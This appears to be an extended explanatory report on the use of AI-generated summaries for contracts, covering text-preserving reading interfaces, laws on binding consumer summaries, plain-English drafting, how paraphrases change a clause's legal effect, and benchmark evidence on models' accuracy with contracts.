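Some researchers think that even a well-linked summary puts too much between the reader and the text. They prefer a text-preserving view, which highlights or fades the original words and adds none of its own. In *AI-Resilient Interfaces*, Glassman, Gu and Kummerfeld (2024) set out the principle behind this approach, which is that people need to be able to notice the choices an AI system has made for them and have enough context to judge those choices. They do not think a confidence rating from the system is enough, because it may be high when the system is wrong.

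Summaries do badly by this standard because readers can't tell from a summary what it has left out. Gu, Arawjo and colleagues (2024), in *An AI-Resilient Text Rendering Technique for Reading and Skimming Documents*, compare this problem to that of a spam filter, where nobody can tell from the inbox which genuine emails the filter has removed.

Their alternative is called GP-TSM, short for grammar-preserving text saliency modulation. The software sends GPT-4 one paragraph at a time, with instructions to delete words that add little to the meaning and not to add or change any. GPT-4 sometimes rewords the text anyway, so an ordinary program compares the result with the original, removes any additions and restores any words that GPT-4 replaced.

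The software asks for eight shortened versions and scores each one. The score is the average of four numbers between 0 and 1, which measure:

- how close the version is in meaning to the original paragraph
- how near its length is to 85% of the previous version
- how little GPT-4 reworded
- how grammatical the result is

The software then shortens the best version again in the same way, and continues until GPT-4 finds nothing more to delete.

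The reader sees the whole original paragraph. The words GPT-4 deleted first are in the palest grey, those it deleted later are darker, and those it never deleted are black. A reader in a hurry can read only the black words, which form grammatical sentences, and glance at the grey ones for more detail. Gu and colleagues also tried a slider that hid the paler words, but left it out of the final design, partly because readers need to see a deletion to object to it.

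In a test of GP-TSM, 18 people recruited through university mailing lists read passages from the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate school. With GP-TSM, they took about eight minutes to read a passage and answer four questions, roughly a minute less than with plain text, and got more answers right. When the software simply faded the most common words instead, they did worse than with plain text. Fading the wrong words can therefore do harm, and exam passages give little evidence of how well GPT-4 would choose which words to fade in a contract.

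In the invented contract, GPT-4 might well fade "written" in "written notice", because the sentence reads well without it. A customer who skimmed the black words might then telephone the provider instead of writing. More seriously, the program's measure of meaning compares whole paragraphs, and such measures can give a high score to a version missing one small word, such as "not". The reader could still see the faded word in grey, whereas a generated summary would leave it out.

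Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman make the case for this approach in law in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, a 2025 essay mainly about judges. If the model cannot confidently separate the main point from the detail, GP-TSM shows the paragraph in ordinary black type, so the reader loses only time. They also warn that seeing any single answer, even a random one, can anchor a person's thinking. This is also a good argument against linked summaries. A customer who has just read "You can cancel" may go to the clause looking for confirmation and stop when she finds the number 60.

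However, fading the words does not explain them. GP-TSM works on one paragraph at a time, so the definition of "Fees" would stay several pages away and the customer would have no reason to look for it. A text-preserving view could solve this by copying the original definition in beside the clause, but it could not explain "indemnify" unless the contract defined it.

### What legal professionals thought

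In *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing*, Swoopes, Gu and Glassman (2025) showed GP-TSM to 22 legal professionals with an average of 16.5 years of experience. Among those who compared it with generated summaries, ten preferred GP-TSM and four preferred the summaries.

People who preferred GP-TSM liked having the full text because they could check a point without going back to another document. One said of generated summaries, "I don't know what got left out." Another highly praised Harvey, an AI product for lawyers, but would trust their own reading of a contract with GP-TSM more.

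The four who preferred summaries also had good reasons. One wanted interpretation, as in a conversation with a colleague, and thought GP-TSM offered only a modified version of the original text. Another found it hard to ignore the grey words and tried to read everything, which took more effort than reading ordinary text. A third thought experienced lawyers already skim well enough without help. The fourth repeated the argument for substitution from within the profession, saying that summaries were easier for people who might otherwise avoid reading at all.

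The ten-to-four split in favor of GP-TSM over summaries is weak evidence about contracts. Gu and Glassman had helped create GP-TSM, and the interviewers demonstrated it themselves, so people may have been polite about it. The demonstration also used research papers, not legal documents. When discussing where they would use it, seven people warned against using it for texts in which every word matters, such as contracts and statutes. Three of those seven had preferred GP-TSM to summaries. One person who had preferred summaries called it "totally useless" for a lawyer, who has to read every word. Seven others thought it would suit long or formulaic documents, and their examples included contracts.

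Several people asked for summaries of clauses with direct links to the text, and one wanted defined terms to expand on the spot so that readers wouldn't have to scroll back to the definitions. Swoopes and colleagues also heard from someone who distrusted AI answers about contracts with many routes to termination, because the answer to a simple question could give the wrong route.

Readers may skip words even when every word stays on the screen. One of the ten people who preferred GP-TSM said it was "basically sparing me from doing the first reading." A customer who read only the black words would depend on a model's judgement of what mattered, much as she would with a summary, but the sentence about outstanding fees would still be on her screen.

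## The case for making the short version binding

A customer with a well-linked summary still reads an easy version of her contract while a court enforces a harder one. Some people would rather make the short version binding than improve its links to the full text. A customer who acted on the short version would then be acting on the contract itself.

Lawmakers could make a company's summary binding by making it part of the contract. Alternatively, drafters could write the contract so plainly that nobody needs a summary.

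### What force lawmakers give to summaries

Phone and broadband companies in the European Union have had to give consumers a contract summary since December 2020. Article 102 of the *European Electronic Communications Code* (2018) lists the minimum contents, including the prices, the length of the contract and the conditions for renewing and ending it. Companies fill in a standard template. It is one page long for a single service and up to three for a bundle, according to answers from the European Commission in EUbusiness' *Contract summary template* (2019). If technical reasons prevent a company from supplying the summary before the sale, the contract takes effect only once the consumer has received it and confirmed that she agrees.

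Under paragraph 4, the information in the summary becomes "an integral part of the contract", and the company cannot change it without the consumer's express agreement. An entire-agreement clause should therefore not be able to exclude that information.

But paragraph 4 gives the same status to the much fuller information that companies must also provide before the sale. Suppose a broadband company's summary gives a price of €30 a month, but the fuller document raises it to €35 after six months. Both prices would be part of the contract, and Article 102 has no rule for choosing between them. The consumer would probably have the better case, because an EU directive on unfair terms requires courts to interpret ambiguous terms in their favour. American employers must summarise their benefit plans for staff, and similar conflicts have led to lawsuits.

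Omissions are harder to deal with. Every telecoms summary opens with three fixed sentences. In the copy of *Contract Summary Template* from Nkom, Norway's telecoms regulator, the third is "Complete information about the service is provided in other documents." The official instructions in *Contract Summary Template* (2020) forbid companies to alter it. If a summary gave the notice period but left out a condition about unpaid fees, the company could argue that the condition was among the details provided elsewhere. The consumer could reply that the Code requires the summary to include the conditions for ending the contract. Even if she proved that the company had broken the Code, the condition might still bind her.

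The Code therefore adds a short binding text to the long one without replacing it. The short text is not easy to write, even though the Code lists what to include. BEREC, the body of European telecoms regulators, told the Commission it was "fully aware of the difficulties" of summarising a contract's main elements.

On 21 January 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Networks Act, which would consolidate the Code with other telecoms laws (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). It largely carries over the existing consumer rights, including those on contract information, according to Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for a Regulation for the Digital Networks Act* (2026). The main change to these rules that Technology's Legal Edge (2026) describes is that they would be identical in every member state.

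EU lawmakers were less generous to users of large online platforms. Article 14(5) of the Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to publish a concise summary of their terms. The summary must be in "clear and unambiguous language" and include the remedies open to users. Recital 48, an explanatory note at the start of the European Union's *Digital Services Act*, adds that the summary should tell users how to opt out of optional clauses.

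Neither passage gives the summary any contractual force. Lawmakers knew how to do this, because they had written "an integral part of the contract" into the telecoms code four years earlier. A user who relied on a false summary would have to complain to a regulator or fall back on the general law on misleading statements. A Portuguese thesis, *Terms and Conditions of Online Platforms*, also criticises Article 14 for lacking specific, enforceable rules on readability.

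The *TLDR Act*, a bill before the U.S. Congress, would expressly deny the summary contractual force. Senators Bill Cassidy and Ben Ray Luján introduced it in the Senate in March 2025. Loeb & Loeb's *Too Long; Didn’t Read* (2022) describes an earlier version from 2022. In his office's *Luján, Cassidy, Trahan Reintroduce TLDR Act to Increase Online Transparency*, Luján complains that companies bury critical details about their data policies.

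The bill would direct the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, to require a "truthful and non-misleading" summary at the top of a company's terms of service. Small businesses would be exempt. The summary would cover the sensitive data the company handles, any waiver of the right to join a class action, data breaches in the past three years and the time needed to read the full terms. The bill does not list renewal or cancellation terms, though the FTC could add them.

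Under section 2(b), the duty to publish a summary "does not create any new contractual obligation". The FTC could act against a company whose summary was misleading, and so could a state's attorney general if the practice affected at least 1,000 residents. But the bill would not help a customer enforce the summary as a term of her contract.

The bill is closer to the case for clause links. It would require companies to electronically tag the passages in the full terms that contain the information on the list, so software could take a reader from the summary to the right clause. PolicySoup's *TLDR Act* listed it as still in committee in mid-2026, and the bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

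The newest European proposal, the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), deals with renewal more directly. It was published on 11 November and includes "fairness in contracts" among its subjects. MainWP's *Digital Fairness Act Could Reshape Online Business* (2026) reports that sellers could no longer make a contract's length and automatic renewal less prominent than other important information. Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Digitalregeln* that a free trial would become a paid subscription only if the consumer expressly confirmed this when the trial ended. Busch, a law professor at Osnabrück, regrets that the rule would not cover trials that cost a token €1.

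According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. None of these measures would give a summary contractual force. But the rule on free trials would protect people who read nothing, because the deal would end instead of continuing if they did nothing. The customer in the invented contract could not use that rule, because she is running a business and the act protects consumers.

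### Why Creative Commons keeps its summary out of the licence

Creative Commons, a nonprofit, writes free copyright licences that authors can use to let others share their work. Each licence has a full legal text, called the legal code, a short readable page, called the deed, and a version for software to read. *What our licenses do* calls the deed a "user-friendly interface" to the legal code but not part of it. The deed for *Attribution-NoDerivatives 4.0 International* says more bluntly that it "is not a license and has no legal value."

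Creative Commons' *Deed*, a set of design notes for version 4.0, gives some of the thinking behind this. The deed leaves out parts of the licence, although every part is there for a reason. One deed also has to serve every version of a licence, and the versions differ, so a binding deed would need a separate text for each. The 1.0 licences, for example, included warranties, while later ones generally do not.

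The notes also describe a mistake in an earlier deed, which required users to credit the author "in the manner specified". This wording seemed to let authors demand more than the licence required, and Creative Commons removed it. If the deed had been binding, authors might have been able to make those demands. Creative Commons made this mistake even though it had no commercial reason to mislead anyone.

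The organisation considered linking the whole deed to the legal code, but some statements drew on several parts of the code, and some parts had no corresponding statement. It also worried that people would click through every link and think they had read the licence. It settled for pop-up explanations, most of which linked to more information.

This is good evidence that a short text can be useful without being binding, but the comparison with an ordinary contract is imperfect. A photographer who chooses a Creative Commons licence has written neither the deed nor the legal code, so it would be harsh to make her give up rights because the two differed. A company that writes both its contract and its summary has less excuse for differences between them.

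### Misleading summaries and headings

A company that writes its own summary also has a reason to make the contract look better than it is. It can do this without writing anything false by leaving out a harsh term, such as the power to close accounts that a reader in TermSight's first study found missing. The omission makes the summary shorter as well.

Policy names caused trouble too. All 20 readers in that study used them to decide what to open, but Huang and colleagues report that 17 could not tell from the names whether a policy contained anything important. Eleven were unsure which policies were part of the terms, because companies scatter links to them through the text, and one reader described being "lost in a whole tree of information".

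A misleading heading poses little contractual risk to a company whose terms, like Reddit's, give headings no role in interpretation. Such clauses make sense because two or three words cannot cover everything beneath them, but readers rely on headings to find their way around. A company could similarly limit its risk from a misleading summary by labelling it "for convenience only". The telecoms code prevents this, but Article 14(5) and the TLDR Act do not.

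Making summaries binding would give companies a reason to stop making their contracts sound more favorable than they are. If "You can cancel with 60 days' notice" were a term of the invented contract, the provider might lose its condition about fees, so its lawyers would want to review the line before customers saw it. They would probably add so many conditions that the summary became nearly as long as the contract.

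The telecoms template restricts this with fixed headings and a page limit. A template is workable there because broadband contracts are much alike, but a regulator could hardly write one for every kind of business contract.

A binding rule would also fail to cover many generated summaries, since a court could hardly hold a company to one that the customer's own chatbot wrote. Someone would have to check the summaries that companies do supply, and a landlord with one flat to let might prefer not to offer one.

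### Writing the contract in plain English

A company can avoid having two texts by writing one that people can follow. The renewal clause of the invented contract and the definition of "Fees" come to 66 words. A plain version needs only 40:

> This contract costs $500 a month until 31 December, then renews for another year. To stop it renewing, first pay everything we have charged you, even charges you dispute, then make sure we receive your written notice by 1 November.

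A customer who read this would know about the disputed invoice without looking anything up.

Still, simpler wording does not guarantee that people will understand or care. In *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (2016), the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton showed Americans different versions of a privacy notice, then asked them for very personal information, including details of their sexual behaviour. Some versions followed recommended practice for simplifying notices, and one resembled a warning label. The simpler versions had little or no effect on how well people understood the notice, how much they disclosed or what rights they thought they had.

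In a slightly more encouraging study for the European Commission the same year, Elshout and colleagues found that shoppers were more likely to read shorter, simpler terms but understood them only a little better. TermSight did not improve understanding, and Huang and colleagues attribute this to the overwhelming amount of information that might matter to a reader.

Plain drafting does not solve that problem. If the average software licence in the browsing study shrank as much as the invented clause did, it would still be about 1,400 words long. There is little reason to think many more shoppers would open it, and people would still ask for summaries.

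These results are less discouraging for someone who comes back to a contract with a particular question. People reading a privacy notice have to weigh a vague future risk, whereas a customer who wants to leave needs a date and a list of things to do. She may ignore the 40 words when she signs but find them very useful when she wants to leave in October.

Plain wording also helps lawyers. For *Even Lawyers Do Not Like Legalese* (2023), Eric Martínez, Francis Mollica and Edward Gibson gave American lawyers contract passages in traditional legal language and in simpler rewrites with the same content. The lawyers understood and remembered the simpler passages better. They also preferred the style of the simpler passages, thought clients would be more likely to sign them and rated them just as enforceable.

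In earlier work, the same researchers traced much of the difficulty to long clauses in the middle of sentences. "The Customer, if no Fees, including any that the Customer disputes, are outstanding, may give notice" is hard to read even though most of its words are common.

Many drafters nevertheless prefer old wording because courts have already ruled on it. When a phrase has a settled meaning, both sides can predict what a judge will do, whereas a new phrase may lead to a dispute however clear it looks. The 40-word version could cause such a dispute because "everything we have charged you" could include charges under another contract between the two businesses. The original definition covers only sums charged "under this Agreement". Under the new wording, the customer might have to settle an unrelated bill before she could leave.

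Adding "under this contract" would fix that and keep the sentence easy to read. Drafters can also keep the few terms with a settled legal meaning, such as "indemnify", explain them, and split up the sentences around them. Judges often have to interpret a phrase because people could not agree on what it meant, so a long history in court is not always a reason to keep it.

The drafters do have a point that the evidence is limited, though. The lawyers in the 2023 study gave their opinion on whether the plain passages were enforceable, but no judge ruled on them. A company with thousands of contracts in the old wording might reasonably want more than an opinion before changing them all.

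### Adding each side's AI interpretation

The marketing writer Seth Godin (2026), in *Have your AI call my AI*, proposes that two parties describe their deal in plain English and have their AI systems turn it into a written agreement. They would then append each system's interpretation to the contract "for the avoidance of doubt".

Godin's post does not discuss how a court would treat the appendices. A judge would have to reconcile at least three texts, or four if the parties had also attached their plain-English description. Neither the parol evidence rule nor an entire-agreement clause would normally exclude the interpretations, because they would be in the signed document.

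The appendices would help most if they agreed with each other but not with the contract. If both interpretations of the invented contract allowed the customer to give notice while disputing an invoice, both sides would have signed the same account of their deal. A court might then use that account to interpret the fees condition, or even correct the condition as a shared mistake.

If the appendices disagreed, they could make matters worse. The customer's appendix might read "You can cancel with 60 days' notice", while the provider's might require her to pay every charge first, including disputed ones. A court could then treat the main contract as decisive, and the customer's appendix would have given her only false confidence.

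Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential statement of American contract law, there may be no agreement if the parties attach materially different meanings to their words and each knows what the other means. Signing both interpretations would give each side that knowledge. Courts are reluctant to find that a deal never existed, especially after a year of payments, but a lawyer trying to get a client out of the contract would raise the point.

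The parties could add a clause stating which text prevails. If they chose the main contract, the appendices would have little more force than a Creative Commons deed. If they chose the appendices, each side would need to check them as carefully as any other contract.

Two matching interpretations could also be wrong in the same way, particularly if both sides used the same model. The model might leave out the condition about fees both times.

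Godin's idea would be most useful before anyone signed. If the two interpretations differed, the parties could find the clause that caused the difference and rewrite it. The provider would have to decide whether it wanted to make customers pay disputed charges before they could leave, and the customer would learn about that requirement while she could still refuse it.

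## Whether a paraphrase can keep a clause's legal effect

A better model would avoid some of the faults in "You can cancel with 60 days' notice", but others come from the summary's length. Seven words are too few to state every condition in the renewal clause, so a lawyer with the same limit would also have to leave out the one about fees.

A paraphrase keeps a clause's legal effect if following it always leaves a person in the same position as following the clause. This is a demanding test, because contracts cover many situations that seldom arise. For example, a summary that ignores a clause's rule for disputed invoices fails the test, even if most customers never dispute one and so aren't harmed by the omission.

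If a rival provider used the same contract without the sentence about fees, the seven-word summary would fit both contracts equally well, and a customer who had only the summary could not tell which one she had signed. There are far more possible contracts than seven-word summaries, so some contracts with different effects will always share a summary.

A shorter text can have the same legal effect. The 40-word plain version of the example kept nearly everything in the 66-word original because legal drafting contains a lot of spare wording. Once that is gone, further cuts remove conditions.

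### The renewal clause worked through

The table compares what a customer would expect from the summary with what the contract gives her. In each case she wants to leave.

| What she does | What she expects from the summary | What happens under the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Her letter arrives on 1 November and she owes nothing | Contract ends 31 December | Contract ends 31 December |
| Her letter arrives on 1 March and she owes nothing | Contract ends 30 April | Contract ends 31 December, so she pays $4,000 more |
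| She telephones on 1 October | Contract ends 30 November | Contract renews for a year |
| She posts a letter on 30 October and it arrives on 4 November | Contract ends 29 December | Contract renews for a year |
| Her letter arrives on 1 October, but she has not paid an invoice she disputes | Contract ends 30 November | Contract renews for a year |

The telephone call fails because the contract requires written notice. In the last case, the notice has no effect because the invoice is unpaid. She could still fix this by paying and sending a second letter in time, but nothing in the summary would prompt her to.

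The contract requires 60 days' notice before 31 December, counted from the day the provider receives it. The easiest mistake is to count from the day of posting. The customer posts her letter on 30 October, 62 days before the end of the year, and thinks she has two days to spare. The provider receives it on 4 November, only 57 days before the end of the year. The notice is three days late, so the contract renews for twelve months at $500 a month, which costs her $6,000.

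Even the 1 November deadline is uncertain, because courts sometimes take "at least 60 days" to mean 60 clear days, which leaves out both the day the notice arrives and the day the contract ends. Under that reading, the letter would have to arrive by 31 October.

Courts hold people to this sort of wording. In *Holwell Securities v Hughes* (1974), a buyer had an option to buy a house by giving "notice in writing to" the seller. The buyer posted a letter in time, but it never arrived. The English Court of Appeal held that the buyer had not exercised the option, because notice "to" someone has to reach them. Few people summarizing the clause would think to keep the word "to".

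The word "cancel" is wrong because the customer can only stop the contract from renewing. A better model could correct this with a sentence one word longer: "You can stop renewal with 60 days' notice." A sentence that also covers the written form, receipt and the date takes 13 words: "The provider must get your written notice by 1 November to stop renewal." The condition about fees takes another 11: "and you must first have paid every charge, even disputed ones." The total for this one provision is 24 words, more than Manor and Li's volunteers used, on average, to summarise a whole section.

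### How small changes alter a clause

*Better Call CLAUSE* (2025) tests whether models notice flaws in contracts, including omissions and misused terminology. A paraphrase of a sound contract can introduce the same flaws.

A paraphrase can change a clause's legal effect by changing or dropping a word such as "shall" or "may". "The Provider may refund unused months" leaves the decision to the provider, but the shorter "The provider refunds unused months" is a promise. Rewriting "The Customer shall keep backup copies" as "You can keep backups" makes a duty sound like a suggestion. Swoopes and colleagues give "will" and "shall" as a pair where a slight rewording can have significant implications. In the example contract, "may not give notice" is a ban, but in everyday English it could mean only that the customer might decide not to. A good model should get these right, because the correct word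 is no longer than the wrong one.

An exception may appear in a different clause from the rule it changes. Suppose clause 2 of a contract reads "The price is $500 a month", and clause 9 reads "Notwithstanding clause 2, the Provider may raise the price on renewal." "Notwithstanding" means "despite", so clause 9 overrides clause 2. "You pay $500 a month" is a fair summary of clause 2, but the customer may have to pay more after renewal. If clause 2 had included the words "Subject to clause 9", it would have pointed the model to the exception. With "notwithstanding", only clause 9 mentions the exception, so a model that summarises one passage at a time will miss it when summarising clause 2.

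In one distribution agreement, the defined term "Trademarks" covers only the names listed in Exhibit A, and another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, asked GPT-5.6-terra, an OpenAI model, whether the distributor had to report a confusingly similar name that was not on the list. The model answered correctly only when it was given the definition. The reporting clause contains no sign that the term has a narrow meaning, because the drafter was writing for someone who had already read the definitions.

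Wu and Xiao also made up vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group to compare different kinds of words. Without the definitions, the stronger model, GPT-6-astra, got 36.5% of questions wrong when they depended on a common word with a new meaning, compared with 12.7% for invented words and 4.2% for words used in the usual way. An unfamiliar word at least looks as if it needs explaining. "Fees" is a common word with a new meaning, the kind that caused the most errors.

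A paraphrase that leaves out the details of a cross-reference can be true but nearly useless. For example, "The Customer may end this Agreement early in the cases listed in Schedule 3" might become "You can leave early in some cases", which tells the customer little if Schedule 3 lists only the provider's bankruptcy. Two distant clauses can also conflict without either looking wrong. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026) describes a test of this problem that planted 16 contradictions in four long documents, one of them a software licence and joint development agreement. The documents were too long for any one AI agent to receive in full, so an agent could read its own part perfectly and still be unable to see a conflict with a part it never received.

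A term of art is a phrase to which courts have given a settled technical meaning. In a contract, "time is of the essence" generally means that if one side misses a deadline, even by a little, the other can end the deal. In *Union Eagle v Golden Achievement* (1997), a buyer in Hong Kong was ten minutes late in paying for a flat under a contract with such a term. The seller cancelled the sale and kept the deposit, and the Privy Council in London refused to help the buyer. Paraphrasing the term as "please pay on time" would keep its everyday meaning but leave out the seller's right to cancel.

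Models learn mostly from ordinary writing, which can help when a court wants the ordinary meaning of a word. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (Corbo, 2026) describes how an American judge, Kevin Newsom, asked ChatGPT what "landscaping" ordinarily means, in a case involving an insurer. Newsom also asked about "toboggan", and the answer gave only the sledge, although in some regions the word means a woolly hat. Corbo quotes a standard rule of interpretation that words have their everyday meaning unless the context shows a technical one. A model summarising a contract therefore has to recognise when a technical meaning applies and explain it, which usually takes more words than the original phrase.

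The clause "The Provider shall repair faults within a reasonable time" is deliberately vague, because a misspelt menu and a failed database need different repair times and the parties could not list every fault in advance. The paraphrase "The provider fixes faults within a few days" is easier to understand but adds a deadline that the contract does not contain.

*Thomson* (2026), a report on developing a family of models for legal and other professional work, gives a real example from a model's summary of an English court's guidance on lay helpers who assist people without a lawyer. The guidance mentioned "the circumstances" in which a court might let a helper speak for someone, but one version of the summary said "exceptional circumstances", a stricter test that was not in the document. The phrase probably came from the model's general legal knowledge, and it sounds like something a court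 would write.

Readers can't tell from a summary what it has left out, and a model that checks the summary may not notice either. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a test of models on South Korean court work, includes a summary of a judgment that a contract was void because a party lacked the mental capacity to make it. The summary gave the correct result but left out the reasons and a point about whether the claim was still procedurally valid. A legal expert called it "directionally correct" but rejected it because it lacked essential material, while the small model Qwen3.5-9B accepted it.

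Models may also supply terms that a contract leaves out. *A Benchmark for Gap and Overlap Analysis* (2026) applied 58 scenarios to ten contracts and asked models whether each contract covered the event, excluded it or did not deal with it. The most common mistake was to treat an event the contract did not deal with as excluded. A customer who is told that her contract "does not allow" something, when the contract doesn't mention it, may give up a right she has under the general law.

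Better prompting can reduce this mistake. *ContractEval* (2025), for example, told models to reply "no related clause" when they found nothing relevant. But no prompt can make a short summary list everything it omits, because the list would be longer than the summary.

### How accurate models are on contracts

Most recent tests measure part of summarising, such as finding a clause or answering a question about it. *A Few Good Clauses*, by Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), is the closest to the example. They gave models 24 contracts from American companies' public filings, each in full, and asked for up to 26 facts about each, such as the parties, the end date and the notice period. At least two lawyers had reviewed every contract to produce the correct answers.

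The scores are F1 scores, which combine two measures. Precision, *P*, is the share of the model's answers that are right, and recall, *R*, is the share of the right answers that it found. The formula is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), and a perfect score is 1. These are the results for three leading models of the time:

| Fact | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 26 | 0.820 | 0.817 | 0.779 |
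| Notice period for renewal | 0.750 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Type of renewal | 0.870 | 0.766 | 0.809 |
| Length of renewal | 0.667 | 0.615 | 0.667 |
| Notice period for termination | 0.688 | 0.710 | 0.765 |
| Annual value of the contract | 0.435 | 0.476 | 0.250 |

Two of the models found the notice period for renewal (the "60 days" in the example) without error, but they were less accurate on how the contract renewed and for how long. The one-line summary in the example also gets only the number right.

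The models did somewhat better than the table suggests. For some facts, the scoring program accepted only an exact match, and it did not convert dates or sums of money into a common format. The annual value may also require a calculation, such as converting $500 a month to $6,000 a year. The perfect scores may rest on very few contracts. Only about a quarter of the contracts used to develop the researchers' own model had a notice period for renewal, and at that rate about six of the 24 would have one.

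Lincoln and colleagues work for Onit, a legal software company, and their own smaller model scored highest, at 0.842. Its small lead matters less here than the many mistakes that all the systems made by this measure.

Finding a clause is easier than applying it. When Wu and Xiao added definitions to a standard clause-finding test, scores changed by at most 0.3 points. A model can copy the sentence about outstanding fees without knowing what "Fees" means, so a high extraction score is weak evidence that it understands defined terms.

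Using 6,529 questions from 303 commercial contracts, Wu and Xiao estimated that GPT-5.6-terra would wrongly answer 13.2% of questions that depended on a definition if it didn't have that definition. They then supplied the definition for a sample of 1,500 questions, chosen to include more of the hard ones, and accuracy rose only from 78.7% to 84.0%. The model corrected 163 of its 320 wrong answers but also changed 83 right answers to wrong ones.

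Some of the answers marked wrong may have been right. A model wrote the questions and the answer key, and when two other models checked 20 of the contract questions, both supported the key for only 13. One of the researchers reviewed 27 questions from across the study, mostly ones on which the checking models had disagreed, and judged 14 invalid or poorly supported. The 13.2% is therefore a rough figure, and it comes from questions designed to be trickier than the ones people will ask.

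The results for the made-up vocabularies are easier to interpret because the researchers had fixed the meanings in advance. With these vocabularies, a short explanation based on the definition cut GPT-6-astra's error rate from 18.2% to 1.8%. Developers can therefore prevent many mistakes about defined terms by making sure the model receives the definition. But many systems search a long contract and pass only a few extracts to the model, and in Wu and Xiao's tests the extracts included the relevant definition only 29% to 44% of the time.

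The models do much better at legal exams than at checking contracts. *Thomson* reports scores of 93.6 for GPT-5.4, 94.7 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 95.9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the multiple-choice part of the American bar exam. On ContractScrub, a test of spotting problems with defined terms and other drafting errors in 44 contracts, the same models scored 65.4, 61.7 and 59.6. Checking a contract may require finding a definition 30 pages away, whereas an exam question contains all the facts needed to answer it.

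*XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) reports a similar gap for Japanese contracts. It used twelve model contracts published with official commentary to test Claude Opus 5.5 on drafting and review. When Claude drafted a contract from a list of agreed terms, it implemented 97.8% of them correctly. When it reviewed a single clause for a client, listing the risks and suggesting changes, it covered only 47.5% of the points in the commentary. No human lawyers took the test, and a good lawyer might also skip some of those points. Still, summarising is closer to review than to drafting, because the language model has to decide what the client needs to know.

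The best direct evidence on legal summaries comes from court cases. In *Gavel*, Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) had 12 models summarise 100 cases, mostly from 2025, and compared the summaries with ones by legal experts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a precision of 66.6% and a recall of 55.3% on a checklist of important facts, even though the prompt told it what was on the checklist. For ten of the 12 models, precision was at least ten points higher than recall. The models left out important facts more often than they made things up, and were especially likely to omit rare items such as settlements.

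These models are now more than a year old, and the case files were far longer than most contracts, at about 32,000 to over 500,000 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by about 10% between the shortest files and the longest. But rare items are a problem in contracts too. Many contracts have a notice period, but few forbid the customer to give notice during a dispute over an invoice, so a model that has learned what summaries usually contain may well miss the unusual clause.

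Dou and colleagues found that recall rose by an average of 28 points when models worked through the files in pieces and collected the facts as they went. In *Terminators*, Mridul, Kang and Seneviratne (2025) had already reported that the older GPT-4o missed terms in OpenAI's terms of service when it received the whole document, even when several copies of the model worked in parallel, and found more when it read one paragraph at a time. Isolated passages lack context, as TermSight's faulty labels showed, so a careful system would then check the collected terms against the whole contract.

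Omissions are also the most common failure in generated summaries of medical records, according to *OmitEHR* (2026). The paper describes a program trained on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences doctors would include in a summary. The program then flags any that a model left out. Two doctors reviewed the flagged sentences for 25 admissions. The summaries had an average of 5.6 medically important omissions that at least one doctor confirmed. The same method could work for contracts, but it would need far more good summaries to learn from than Manor and Li collected.

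Public tests may also overstate the models' accuracy. Researchers have to use contracts they can publish, such as those in company filings, and most contracts are private. Docusign's Thygesen told The Verge that the company had developed its extraction software on public agreements and reached very good accuracy, as judged by people. He said accuracy fell by 15 percentage points when customers began using the software on their private agreements. He described the drop as the difference between a useful first draft and feeling that "I have to redo everything this thing does."

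Thygesen said Docusign had since regained most of the loss, using 150 million private agreements whose owners had consented to their use. He did not give the accuracy before or after, and he was talking about extracting data for businesses, not summaries for signers. He also said no one would ever get to 100 percent. The drop in accuracy is a good reason to doubt that a score on company filings will hold for a landlord's home-made lease.

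### How rare errors add up

Suppose a model writes a summary of 40 statements, each with a 0.5% chance of being wrong, and an error in one makes an error in another no more likely. The chance that all 40 are right is 0.995 multiplied by itself 40 times, or about 82%. The other 18% of summaries contain at least one error:

1 − (1 − 0.005)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.18

The 0.5% figure is only an illustration, but it is much lower than the overall error rates in the tests of real contracts. If the rate fell to 0.1%, about 4% of summaries would still contain an error. To bring that down to 1%, the model would have to make no more than about one mistake per 4,000 statements.

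A customer who relies only on the statement about renewal faces a smaller risk, a 0.5% chance of being misled. A platform that produces a million such summaries a year would send out about 180,000 containing errors, though many of the errors would never matter to anyone.

In practice, errors tend to come in groups. A model that misunderstands "Fees" may get the statements about payment, notice and refunds wrong together. The average stays at one error for every five summaries, but fewer summaries contain errors, and those that do contain more of them. If errors always came in groups of five, only 4% of summaries would contain any.

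Asking the model again is a poor way to catch these errors. Wu and Xiao put their made-up questions to DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model, and asked each one ten more times. For 41% of the questions it had got wrong, it gave the same wrong answer all ten times. The model's stated confidence was also little help, and for common words with new meanings, it was no better than chance at separating wrong answers from right ones.

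A second model helps less than it would if the two models' errors were independent, because the same things are hard for both. If two models each made independent errors in 0.5% of statements, both would be wrong about the same statement only once in 40,000. But on the made-up questions, DeepSeek V4 Flash got wrong 78% of the questions that GPT-6-astra got wrong, compared with the 29% expected from independent errors.

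All of this arithmetic concerns statements that are wrong. A summary could have 40 correct statements and still leave out the one about fees.

### Lawyers summarise and make mistakes too

The best reply to these worries is that people have always relied on summaries of contracts. A company director rarely reads a 200-page loan agreement before signing it. She reads a few pages from her lawyers, who have left out most of the contract and may have misread some of it. Corbo points out that human lawyers "hallucinate" too, sometimes in good faith and sometimes deliberately. Lincoln and colleagues report that models matched or beat junior lawyers at reviewing contracts in their company's 2024 study, and today's models are much stronger.

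This is a good argument that a summary can be worth having despite errors, because nobody expects lawyers' summaries to be free of them. It also shows that losses due to length are not specific to language models, since a lawyer's seven-word summary would lose as much as a model's.

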